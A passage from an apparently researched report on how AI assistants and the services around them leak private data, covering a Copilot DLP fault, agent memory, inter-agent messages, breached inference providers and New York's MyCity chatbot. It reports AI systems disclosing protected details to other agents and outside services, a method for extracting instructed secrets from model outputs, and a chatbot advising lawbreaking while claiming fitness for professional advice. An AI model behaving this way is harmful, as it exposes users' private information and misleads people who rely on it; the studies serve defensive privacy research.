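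Both kinds of check can also fail for more mundane reasons. In one method that Microsoft describes, a customer's application passes the user's identity to the search service as text, and the service excludes documents that don't match it. If a programming mistake made the application pass the wrong identity, the user would see someone else's results. The service also reads at most 1,000 permission entries for each SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that the service may not enforce any entries beyond that limit.

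A supplier that runs one assistant for many companies also has to keep their data apart. It can build a separate index for each customer, or put everything in one index, mark each passage with its owner and filter every search by customer. Separate indexes cost more, but they prevent a forgotten filter from mixing two customers' files. Neither arrangement prevents leaks through a badly designed cache, which Zhang and colleagues list as a route to disclosure. A cache stores answers for reuse when the same question comes up again. If it stores them under the wording of the question alone, an employee who asks "What was our revenue last month?" could receive another company's figure.

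### Sensitivity labels and DLP rules

While a permission list controls who may open a document, a sensitivity label marks how confidential it is, and a DLP rule can act on the label. A company might let its lawyers read files marked "Highly Confidential" but forbid Copilot to process them. Such a label and rule would have kept the salary spreadsheet out of the team leader's answer even though its permissions were wrong. Somebody has to apply the label, though. Software that detects personal data can label some files automatically, but it also makes mistakes.

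A label gives less protection without a data loss prevention (DLP) rule. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) noted that Copilot Chat could still show a labelled file's metadata, such as its name, but found that a DLP rule prevented this. According to Microsoft's current documentation, however, a blocked file can still appear among an answer's citations, where a title such as "Leeds office redundancies, March" would reveal a good deal.

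Microsoft lists other gaps in these rules. They don't cover emails sent before 2025 or calendar invitations, they can't scan files that a user uploads into the chat, and a change to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. They also covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage for individual users, because Copilot's software found a file's label by looking up its online address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that Word, Excel and PowerPoint would pass on the label directly, which extends the rules to files stored anywhere. Microsoft first planned to finish the change by late April, then moved the date to May, and revised the timetable again in June.

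### The Copilot fault of January and February 2026

On 21 January 2026, customers began to report that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential, although they had set up data loss prevention (DLP) rules to prevent it. The fault, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, was in Copilot Chat's "Work" tab, as Underhill reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026). In a notice of 3 February, Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected, according to Office 365 for IT Pros.

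According to Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*, Microsoft told the BBC that the emails were ones the user had written, stored in the desktop version of Outlook. That description may be slightly too narrow, because replies usually include the earlier messages and so contain other people's words. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumed that Copilot could read whole threads this way, including incoming mail.

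Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February and was still rolling it out across its servers on 10 February. By 20 February the fix had reached most affected customers, TechInformed reported, and Microsoft expected to finish by the 24th. Some customers may therefore have had the fault for a month or more after the first reports. The public notices did not include the date the defect entered the code, so nobody outside Microsoft can say how long it had existed before those reports. They also did not include the number of organisations affected or the number of emails Copilot processed. Office 365 for IT Pros asked Microsoft to publish a report on the cause. Copilot had about 15 million paid users at the time, but the fault could only have affected those who had a labelled email in one of the two folders, were covered by a DLP rule and asked a question that touched on the email.

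Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". It accepted that Copilot should have excluded the emails, but said its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact.

Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, calls this technically true but beside the point. Customers had decided that the AI should not process these emails, and it did so anyway, regardless of who read the summaries. Freestone also objects that the labels, the DLP rules and Copilot all belonged to one platform, so a single fault defeated every safeguard and customers had no independent way to detect it. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells the kind of separate controls the article recommends. The article also overstates how hard the fault was for customers to detect, since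 they were the first to report it.

Microsoft's defence is fairly strong about harm to individuals. A person who sees a summary of her own draft has learned nothing she shouldn't know, so this is a much milder failure than the salary spreadsheet. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, an entry AI generated from news coverage, describes "unauthorized access to private emails", which goes beyond the known facts. But Freestone is right that authorised reading doesn't settle the matter. A law firm may have promised a client that no AI would process the client's documents, and the fault would break that promise even if only the client's own lawyer saw the result. Copilot could also have put a line from a confidential draft in a project update, which the user then sent to forty people without recognising the line's source.

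Underhill advises customers to test whether their labels and rules work. Office 365 for IT Pros did this after the fix had arrived, using a labelled email about an imaginary "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. In January, the same test on a message in the inbox would presumably have passed too, so a useful test needs a labelled message in every folder. According to the site, Sent Items was an obvious place for Microsoft to check before release.

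### What an assistant remembers

Permissions, labels and DLP rules control what gets into the context window. They don't help when information belongs there but the assistant uses it for the wrong purpose.

Memory often puts private information within an assistant's reach. Many assistants save short notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. Suppose a woman mentions in March that she is having fertility treatment, because she wants to know whether a painkiller is safe. In May she asks the assistant to draft an email to her manager requesting Tuesday mornings off. The treatment is the reason for the request, so mentioning it makes the draft seem more complete and persuasive. If the assistant includes it, she will probably notice and delete it, but she would not have that chance if an agent sent the email for her. A permission check would not prevent the disclosure, because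 the note is hers and she is the one asking.

*Got a Secret?* suggests that AI agents disclose private information more often when they deal with one another over time. In an existing test of single replies, OpenAI's models disclosed private information inappropriately 19.95 per cent of the time. On a simulated social network, where thousands of agents interacted for an imaginary month, the figure was 45.30 per cent. The difference cannot be attributed to longer contact alone, because the tests differed in other ways, including the social pressure the simulation put on some agents to talk. Agents were also eight times more likely to reveal something sensitive after seeing another agent do it. There is still little evidence on memory itself. *Loose Lips* (2026) points out that two earlier tests of privacy among agents do not isolate failures in conversations with persistent memory.

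### Traces of a secret in an ordinary answer

An answer can reveal information about a secret without stating it. Each token's probability depends on everything in the context window, so changing one item there slightly changes the odds of many words, even in an answer about something else. An instruction to keep a particular number secret can have a larger effect, because it makes the model avoid that number.

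Suppose an operator tells a model to keep the number 47 secret, and users ask it for random two-digit numbers from 00 to 99. If the model had no secret and chose evenly, it would pick 47 about once in 100 times. The chance that any given number would be missing from 1,000 picks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If 47 never appears in 1,000 picks, users therefore have strong evidence that it is the secret number, even though the model has never written it.

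*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in eight commercial models available in April 2026. The researchers gave each model a secret number of one, two, four or eight digits, told it never to reveal the number, and collected its answers to unrelated requests. For each length, they drew 1,000 secrets at random and took ten answers to each request. A separate program, trained on one model's answers, then tried to work out the secrets behind other answers from the same model. When the researchers asked for the secret directly, the models refused all 160 times.

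The program nevertheless recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When its requests were fixed in advance, it recovered 44 per cent of four-digit secrets in full from each model. When it could base later requests on what it had already worked out, it recovered 82 per cent from Claude Opus. With eight-digit secrets, its best result was 41 per cent of individual digits correct, on Gemini, where guessing would get 10 per cent. Fairoze and colleagues report that it did no better than chance against GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast on secrets of four or more digits. These are the best results across many kinds of request, of which requests for lists of numbers revealed the most and open-ended questions almost nothing.

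A colleague reading an assistant's email would never notice traces like these, so they are a minor source of accidental disclosure. They matter in practice because a filter that searches an answer for the secret will miss them. The experiments also cast doubt on the common precaution of telling a model very firmly to keep something private. On Claude Opus 4.6, the program identified 64 per cent of digits after a long, emphatic confidentiality policy, but only 5 per cent, no better than guessing, after a short instruction. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini avoided the secret almost completely whatever the wording. When the context window held several numbers of the same length, the program could recover only the protected one.

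Fairoze and colleagues propose that this avoidance, which they call suppression, causes the leak. They measure it as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(chance)

where P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers of that length that the model writes, and P(chance) is how often it would appear if the model chose evenly. A score of 1 means that the model never writes it. Across the eight models, more suppression went with more leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the models that leaked and those that didn't, however, and among the leaky ones the order is unclear.

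The researchers also tested personal memories, using Claude Opus 4.6 and one fictional user. A trained program judged from routine answers whether a particular memory, such as a health condition, had been in the context window. It detected about 64 per cent of the memories that were there, but raised a false alarm for about 32 per cent of those that weren't. An ordinary language model looking for explicit mentions detected 8 per cent, with 2 per cent false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, the trained program detected 14 per cent. Irrelevant memories therefore influence answers, but an observer who wanted few false alarms would miss most of them.

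Differential privacy, the guarantee that limits how much one record can affect a trained model, can also describe a single answer. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, derive the limit

ε ≤ 2Δ*L* / *T*

Here Δ is the most that changing one record in the company's data can alter the model's score for any token, *L* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If Δ is 0.05 and *T* is 1, ε is at most 1 for a 10-token answer, which is a fairly strict limit, but it can reach 10 for a 100-token answer, which guarantees very little. Short answers are therefore easier to protect than long ones, although the limit describes the worst case and most long answers reveal far less. Raising the temperature also tightens the limit, but it makes answers more random and usually worse.

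### Messages between agents

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents, which send one another messages that no user sees. For example, a patient might ask a clinic's assistant for a follow-up appointment. One agent finds a free time and asks a second agent to verify the booking. The patient receives a confirmation with no medical details, but the message to the second agent contains her entire medical record. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) report in *AgentLeak* that they found this pattern when they audited real healthcare systems.

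They then built a test with 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical task came with 29 sensitive details, of which the agents needed about three. The researchers ran every task on five models, once with a single agent and once with two. They counted a leak whenever an unneeded detail appeared in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory. A human expert checked 100 of the detected leaks and agreed that 94 were leaks.

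With two agents, 27.2 per cent of final answers contained a leak, compared with 43.2 per cent with one agent. But 68.8 per cent of runs leaked in messages between the agents and 46.7 per cent in shared memory. In 41.7 per cent of runs the leak was only internal, so a company that checked only what users saw would have missed it. Leak rates differed widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3 per cent of final answers and 28.1 per cent of internal messages, while Mistral Large leaked in 47.5 and 96.2 per cent respectively. Developers have since replaced these models several times.

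Half of the tasks involved no attack, and these are the most relevant to accidental disclosure. In these tasks, agents leaked unneeded details in 26.6 per cent of final answers and 69.3 per cent of internal messages, almost the same as the overall rates. In a smaller set of attack-free runs on four popular systems for building agents, only 28 to 35 per cent of internal messages contained such leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks, but their own breakdown contradicts this, and differences between the tasks seem a more likely explanation.

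"Leak" has a broad meaning in these results. If both agents run on the clinic's own servers and delete their messages afterwards, the patient's record may never reach anyone who shouldn't see it. The risk comes from what happens to the messages next, such as being stored in logs that engineers can read. Data sent to outside tools is more worrying because it leaves the organisation. In a smaller test of 100 tasks per model, agents sent private details to external services in 62 to 86 per cent of cases.

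Part of the explanation may be that models are less careful when they write for a machine. In *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), the same team gave four models a private record and a policy on handling it, and changed only the description of the recipient. In 222 scenarios, the models disclosed protected details in 83.3 per cent of replies to a human user and 94.8 per cent of replies to an AI agent. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers asked for replies in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, with rates of 82.6 per cent for a human and 83.1 per cent for an agent.

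The very high rates reflect requests that the researchers wrote to draw the details out. In a test without that pressure, 12 per cent of replies disclosed details. It's also uncertain whether models reveal more because the recipient is a machine. In a follow-up, GPT-4o revealed an average of 4.2 details to an ordinary person, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the gap between the engineer and the agent could easily be chance. A technical setting may be enough to make the model less cautious. The follow-up found no reliable effect for Llama 3.3, which had shown the largest difference in the main experiment.

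### Keeping data away from tasks that do not need it

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to protect private information. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared this instruction with other controls on attack-free tasks that they chose to be especially difficult. The table gives the share of runs with a leak in each place.

| Control | Final answer | Messages or shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
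| Privacy instruction | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on the final answer | 1% | 31% |

A privacy instruction is worth having because it more than halved the leaks that users could see, but it barely changed what agents told each other. The output filter's near-perfect result applies only to the tasks tested, and the filter had no effect on messages it didn't examine. Giving two agents separate roles also did little to limit internal disclosure, and it doesn't help much if the first can still pass its whole file to the second.

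Separation works better when it limits what the assistant can access. The clinic could give its booking agent a login that opens only the calendar, so the agent would have no medical records to pass on. Users can also limit access by starting a new conversation for an unrelated task, and by switching off memory or deleting notes they don't want the assistant to reuse. The woman who asked about a painkiller could have done so in a chat that saved nothing, though she would then have to explain her circumstances again next time.

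El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a program that masks unneeded details before one agent's message reaches another or goes into shared memory. In 120 tasks, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly because the program hid details that some agents legitimately needed. Masking was easier here than it would be in a real company, because each test task came with a list of permitted details that experts had agreed on. A clinic would have to write and update such a list for every kind of task.

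Some tasks can't be done without private information. *MAGPIE* consists of 200 such tasks, in which agents must use confidential facts while controlling what they reveal. For example, an agent negotiating a house purchase needs to know the buyer's maximum price but should not tell the seller. Since the operator can't withhold the figure from the agent, they have to rely partly on the model's judgement, along with checks on each outgoing message.

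For short numerical secrets, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to write the protected number as often as any other, so that its frequency doesn't reveal it. They don't know how to do this for free text, where nobody can list all the possible secrets. Operators can often avoid the problem by keeping the secret in a separate program. For example, an assistant that books train tickets can ask a payment service to charge "the user's saved card" without having the card number in its context window.

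The salary question has a similar solution. The team leader needed a typical cost but no names. If the firm restricted the spreadsheet and published a table of pay ranges for each job, the assistant could give a useful answer from the table, which would be safe for everyone to read.

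## Leaks in the service around the model

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to tell his employer about his arrest for drink-driving. The chatbot gives him advice and reveals nothing about anybody else. But by the time he reads the advice, the service has probably saved the conversation in a database under a title such as "Telling employer about drink-driving arrest". Advertising software on the page may have copied that title, and his question may have passed through two or three companies on its way to the model. A stranger could learn about the arrest from any of these copies.

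A filter on answers can't prevent this, and a better model wouldn't help either. The filter checks a draft before it reaches the person who asked, and in this case the draft is harmless and he is entitled to read it. The leaked copy takes another path, where the filter doesn't run.

### Data sent to the wrong account

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of other people's chats in their own sidebars. OpenAI took the service offline and explained the fault four days later. ChatGPT cached user information using a program called Redis, and its servers shared a pool of open connections to that cache. Each connection returned replies in the order of the requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection received it.

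Suppose a server requests Anna's list of chats and then cancels. When it next requests Ben's list, it receives Anna's instead. A leftover reply usually caused an error because it was the wrong type of data, but a list of chats looks valid whoever owns it, so Ben's browser would display Anna's chat titles. The bug was in an open-source library, and a change OpenAI made that morning caused a surge in cancelled requests.

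The fault also exposed payment details, including names, email and billing addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI said this may have affected 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Another user could see these details only by opening a particular account page or a misdirected email, and OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else.

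OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. Separate storage for each user gives stronger protection. If the service encrypts Anna's records with a key unique to her account, a misdirected reply reaches Ben as meaningless characters.

### Shared links and public feeds

Most assistants let users share a conversation through a link. The service puts a copy on a page whose address is too long and random to guess in practice. But people post these links on forums and websites, and search engines follow them.

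In 2025, ChatGPT's sharing window included a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note in smaller text that the chat could then appear in web searches. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up about 4,500 shared conversations, some about users' health and relationships. OpenAI quickly removed the checkbox, called it a short-lived experiment that had made accidental sharing too easy, and began removing the pages from search results.

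Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations in its search results. When users pressed the share button, xAI published the conversation on Grok's website without telling them that search engines could find it. xAI gave no public explanation at the time, so it's unclear what it changed.

Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public feed called Discover. By June, journalists had found posts there about medical problems and legal trouble, apparently from people who didn't realise they had published them. Meta replied that chats stayed private unless users took several steps to post them. It then added a warning that posts were public.

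In July 2026, thousands of Claude conversations were also reported to be findable through Google, with contents ranging from cryptocurrency keys to medical records (Staunstrup, 2026, *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*). The users had chosen to create links that anyone who had them could open, but many probably expected only the recipient to do so, not strangers who found them in a search. Staunstrup reported that Anthropic has since closed the gap. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search*, attributes the leak to an unspecified "technical oversight" and treats the harm as continuing until the links stop working.

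The number of listed pages doesn't measure accidental disclosure, because some users wanted an audience. Once a shared page's address is public, it's hard to keep the page out of search results. A website can ask search engines not to fetch a page, but Google may still list the address if another site links to it. An instruction inside the page not to list it is more reliable, but a search engine has to be allowed to fetch the page to read it. A company that also blocks fetching as an extra precaution can therefore stop the instruction from working.

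Links that are private by default avoid most of this. The man with the drink-driving question could share his chat with his sister's account, and a search engine that found the address would get only a login page. A link that expires after a week also limits the damage, though it doesn't delete copies people have already made.

### Databases left open

Unlike people who pressed a button to create a shared link, users of Chat & Ask AI did nothing to expose their conversations. The app is a "wrapper", which passes questions to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its maker, Codeway, kept the conversations in Google's Firebase, a service that stores data for mobile apps. Codeway had set up the access rules wrongly, so an outsider could easily gain the status of an authorised user, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*.

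An independent researcher who goes by Harry found he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He extracted about a million of them, from 60,000 users, to analyse. The database held complete chat histories, including requests for help with suicide, and also exposed users of Codeway's other apps, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026).

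Harry reported the problem to Codeway on 20 January 2026, and the company reportedly fixed all its apps within hours. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* points out that the database may have been open for a long time before that. Harry also scanned 200 iPhone apps for the same mistake and found it in 103.

In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, reported a similar exposure at 302.ai, which gives customers access to many companies' models. The company had left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible storage on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Most of the data by volume was images, video and audio. More than 144,000 files were chat logs, some with dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, and about 26,000 more were compressed archives of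 conversation data. Some logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer service chatbot, whose users had probably never heard of 302.ai. After Cybernews contacted 302.ai, the company took the data offline.

The large numbers in these reports are counts of records that a stranger could have opened. The only person known to have read the Chat & Ask AI messages is Harry, who sampled a million of them. At 302.ai, Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had opened or downloaded anything. But if the company didn't keep a complete record of who accessed its storage, someone could have copied everything without leaving evidence. Whether anyone opened the exposed records affects what a company should tell its customers, and may also affect its duties under breach-notification law.

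Neither exposure required a sophisticated attack, and a basic precaution would have prevented both. Storage should deny every request by default, except when an account is reading its own records. A developer can test this in a few minutes by logging in as one user and requesting another user's chats.

### Trackers on the chat page

Many websites include trackers, which are small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do so that the site can measure its advertising. Trackers usually report the page's address and title. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". Chat sites often give each conversation its own page and have a model write a title that summarises it. A tracker working normally on such a site then sends an advertising company a title such as "Telling employer about drink-driving arrest".

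Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often this happens on 42 chat platforms. In May 2026 they created accounts on each one and asked two questions in separate chats, such as one about the weather and one about finding a dentist. They switched between the chats while software recorded everything the browser sent out. They then searched that traffic for the questions, the titles and the email address they had registered with, excluding traffic to the platform's own company and to ordinary infrastructure. A modified browser also recorded which program read which part of the page.

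| | General-purpose | Education, health and legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms tested | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Sent chat titles to trackers | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Sent the user's exact words | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Sent chat content and the user's email address | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Sent both to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The totals are slightly too high because one service, iAsk, appears twice among the leaking platforms but only once among the 42. Counting it once would leave 20 services sending titles and eight sending exact words.

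The email address can attach a name to the conversation. Some platforms sent it as a hash, a code computed from the address. This gives little protection against a large advertising company, which can compute the same code for every address it already holds and look for a match. Three platforms sent the email address and the chat content in the same message. Others sent them to the same company separately. For seven platforms, the researchers found no shared identifier linking the two, though the company might still link them through the user's IP address.

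Bekos and colleagues tested nine general-purpose platforms more closely. Six leaked as soon as the user sent a question, and all nine leaked when the user returned to an earlier chat, since by then the chat had a title. You.com put the question itself in the page's address, where any tracker could collect it. On two other platforms, Microsoft's Clarity, which records visits so that site owners can replay them, took the question from the text box before the chat had a title. A wellbeing chatbot passed on the researchers' message "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". Bekos and colleagues also describe legal assistants passing on questions about immigration status, but their table records only titles for the two legal services that leaked.

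The researchers ran their tests from one location in the eastern United States, with few repetitions, and accepted every cookie request. The results might differ for a user in Europe who refuses cookies. The study shows that the data reached the trackers' servers, but not that anyone at Google or Meta read it. Several platforms had promised not to share data for targeted advertising, and the researchers suspect that the companies hadn't thought about what ordinary trackers would collect on a chat page.

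ChatGPT and Grok removed these trackers during the study, and TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings after the researchers contacted it. A platform could also use vague page titles, such as "Conversation 14", but a program like Clarity would still read the text on the page. Keeping other companies' scripts off chat pages is safer, and the platform can still count visitors on its own servers. Users can protect themselves with a browser extension that blocks trackers.

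### Prompts stolen from suppliers

Even a chat page with no trackers may send the question to another company, because many apps don't run their own models. Some pay an inference provider, which runs models for others. Others pay a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers. Every company along the way can read the whole question and answer.

To find out what happens to such requests, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained canaries, which are unique fake secrets such as web links and login keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts. Dragos's chief research officer, Moore (2026), reported the results in a post titled *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

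A canary can locate a leak because the researchers use it only once. If they send key A to one provider and key B to another, anyone who later tries key B must have obtained the prompt sent to the second provider. If both providers had received the same key, the researchers would know only that one of them had leaked it. When a provider passes requests to others, a single key isn't enough to locate the leak, so the researchers have to compare routes. If links in prompts to one developer's model leak no matter which provider handles the prompts, the developer is the more likely source.

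Attackers had broken into at least three providers, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the attackers were evidently copying traffic as it arrived.

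Dragos said that real customers' requests were almost certainly copied too. The theft of all 200 keys supports this. If the attackers had copied a random 98 per cent of requests, the chance of getting every key would have been 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, so they were probably copying nearly everything. Canaries reveal a theft only when the thief uses one, so the experiment may have missed other breaches.

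Dragos didn't name the three providers. OpenRouter removed three providers on 22 November but didn't name them either, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, points out that neither company has said whether they are the same three. Some providers have disclosed leaks themselves. Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) about leaked prompts from June and July. According to Cornelißen, an AI coding agent had accidentally published an access code for a private store of saved prompts, and somebody used it to steal the prompts and search them for passwords. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections and, from 21 October to 8 November, could read requests as the server processed them.

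Other suppliers had break-ins around the same time. A security incident at Fireworks AI exposed some users' chats with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking app (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*). According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved data, including chat history, from 18 agents. On 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests being processed on one server, even those in the company's "confidential" mode.

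### Suppliers that kept or passed on prompts

Dragos also found leaks that involved no break-in. On one marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, individuals offered models at low prices, switched on logging and collected customers' prompts. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, manually tried passwords found in two of the prompts. The sellers had legitimate access to the prompts, but trying the passwords was attempted theft.

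One of the stolen keys had reached the marketplace through a router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator has told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. Customers may have chosen the router for its privacy terms, but those terms gave them little protection once their prompts were on a stranger's computer.

Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos didn't name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including prompts sent through American resellers. Somebody posted one of the links in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt was sent, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The Hacker News took this as a sign that whoever posted the link had a saved copy of the full prompt, though a saved list of links would have been enough.

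On 24 November the Chinese developer MiniMax published an explanation of similar behaviour. Its security monitoring had extracted and stored web links from some forwarded requests, and had automatically opened some of those links, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). MiniMax said it had recorded only links and internet addresses, and found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders. It deleted the links and switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed. Another provider, Novita, said a routing fault had wrongly sent some customers' requests to MiniMax.

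If these explanations are right, this was careless handling with no intent to steal. It can still do harm, because a private link to a shared document often works like a password, and a security program that opens the link also fetches the document.

### What a no-retention setting covers

Many prompts in the Dragos experiment carried a setting called zero data retention, which is supposed to mean that a company doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Thieves took some of these prompts in two of the three breaches. The Chinese laboratory's systems opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no retention or no data collection, a higher rate than for its prompts overall. The setting didn't protect these prompts, though the higher rate could reflect the routes they took.

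A no-retention setting is a promise by the company that receives a request not to keep it. The promise doesn't automatically bind any other company the request is passed to, and it can't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote, as quoted in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

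Keeping messages for less time does help against theft from storage, which is what happened at Together AI. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day. An intruder who opens its database finds about 365 million if the service keeps them for a year and 30 million if it keeps them for a month. If the service stores nothing, the intruder has to stay inside and copy messages as they arrive. Together AI has since made no retention the default for new accounts. But operators need logs to find wrong answers, so storing messages for a few weeks may be a reasonable compromise for many services.

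Customers can easily choose the wrong setting. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but still allows providers that store them. Customers who don't want their prompts stored have to request that separately.

A promise like this is more credible if somebody tests it. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that 125 endpoints, each a provider's connection for a particular model, had lost their no-retention status, some only as a precaution. The endpoints must pass checks to regain it. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified every customer who might be affected. It is also adapting Dragos's method for continuous use and checking whether providers forward requests to other companies.

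A business that runs an assistant can do the same on a smaller scale by planting its own canaries and requiring its supplier to list every company that handles a prompt. Dragos recommends that a business choose its providers directly, avoid reseller marketplaces and, for the most sensitive work, run a model on its own computers. The man with the drink-driving question can't take these steps, but he can leave his name and his employer's name out of his prompt.

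## Wrong and unlawful guidance, and who is liable for it

An assistant can also cause harm by getting public information wrong. In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules, and it sometimes told them to break the law. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together on one website. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

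### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY asked the chatbot questions that an employer, shopkeeper or landlord might ask, and it got several basic rules backwards.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take a share of workers' tips? | Yes | No. State labour law forbids employers to keep any part of a tip. |
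| Can a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No. Since 2020, shops and restaurants have had to accept cash, with narrow exceptions such as online orders. |
| Can a landlord turn away a tenant who pays with a housing voucher? | Yes | No, except in rare circumstances. City law bans discrimination by source of income. |

The chatbot also gave different people different answers. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and it answered no. When The Markup asked the same question twice in the same words, both replies were very different from the one the lawyer got.

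Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but he kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. His chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that made many mistakes at first but improved. The comparison is partly fair, since real users ask questions that testers don't think of. But bad legal guidance can be harder to detect than bad directions, because a waiter whose employer starts taking a cut of the tips may never learn that a chatbot was the reason.

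The city also rewrote the warning on the page. The old one said the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new one called it a beta product and told users to check its answers against the links and not to treat those answers as legal or professional advice. The city's technology office pointed to this warning when it defended the chatbot to reporters (Engadget, *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

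The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 2025) covers the whole MyCity project, which had cost more than $100 million. Its findings on the chatbot are mostly about missing and inconsistent answers. The technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer and found that it had not answered 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. When the auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, while "5 year old kid" worked, and typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak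 English as a second language.

The technology office said only about 2.25 per cent of responses drew negative feedback, while the auditors said 71 per cent of the feedback was negative. Both figures probably come from much the same ratings. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. Fifty is 71 per cent of 70 and about 2.3 per cent of 2,200. Neither percentage measures how often the answers were wrong, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, and a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

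The office also claimed that over 95 per cent of answers were accurate. It had divided by the number of prompts recorded in its report, which was smaller than the number of questions people asked. The auditors divided by the number of questions asked and got between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August 2025. At those rates, about 160 to 330 of 2,200 questions would not get an accurate answer. When the auditors recommended structured testing, the office replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

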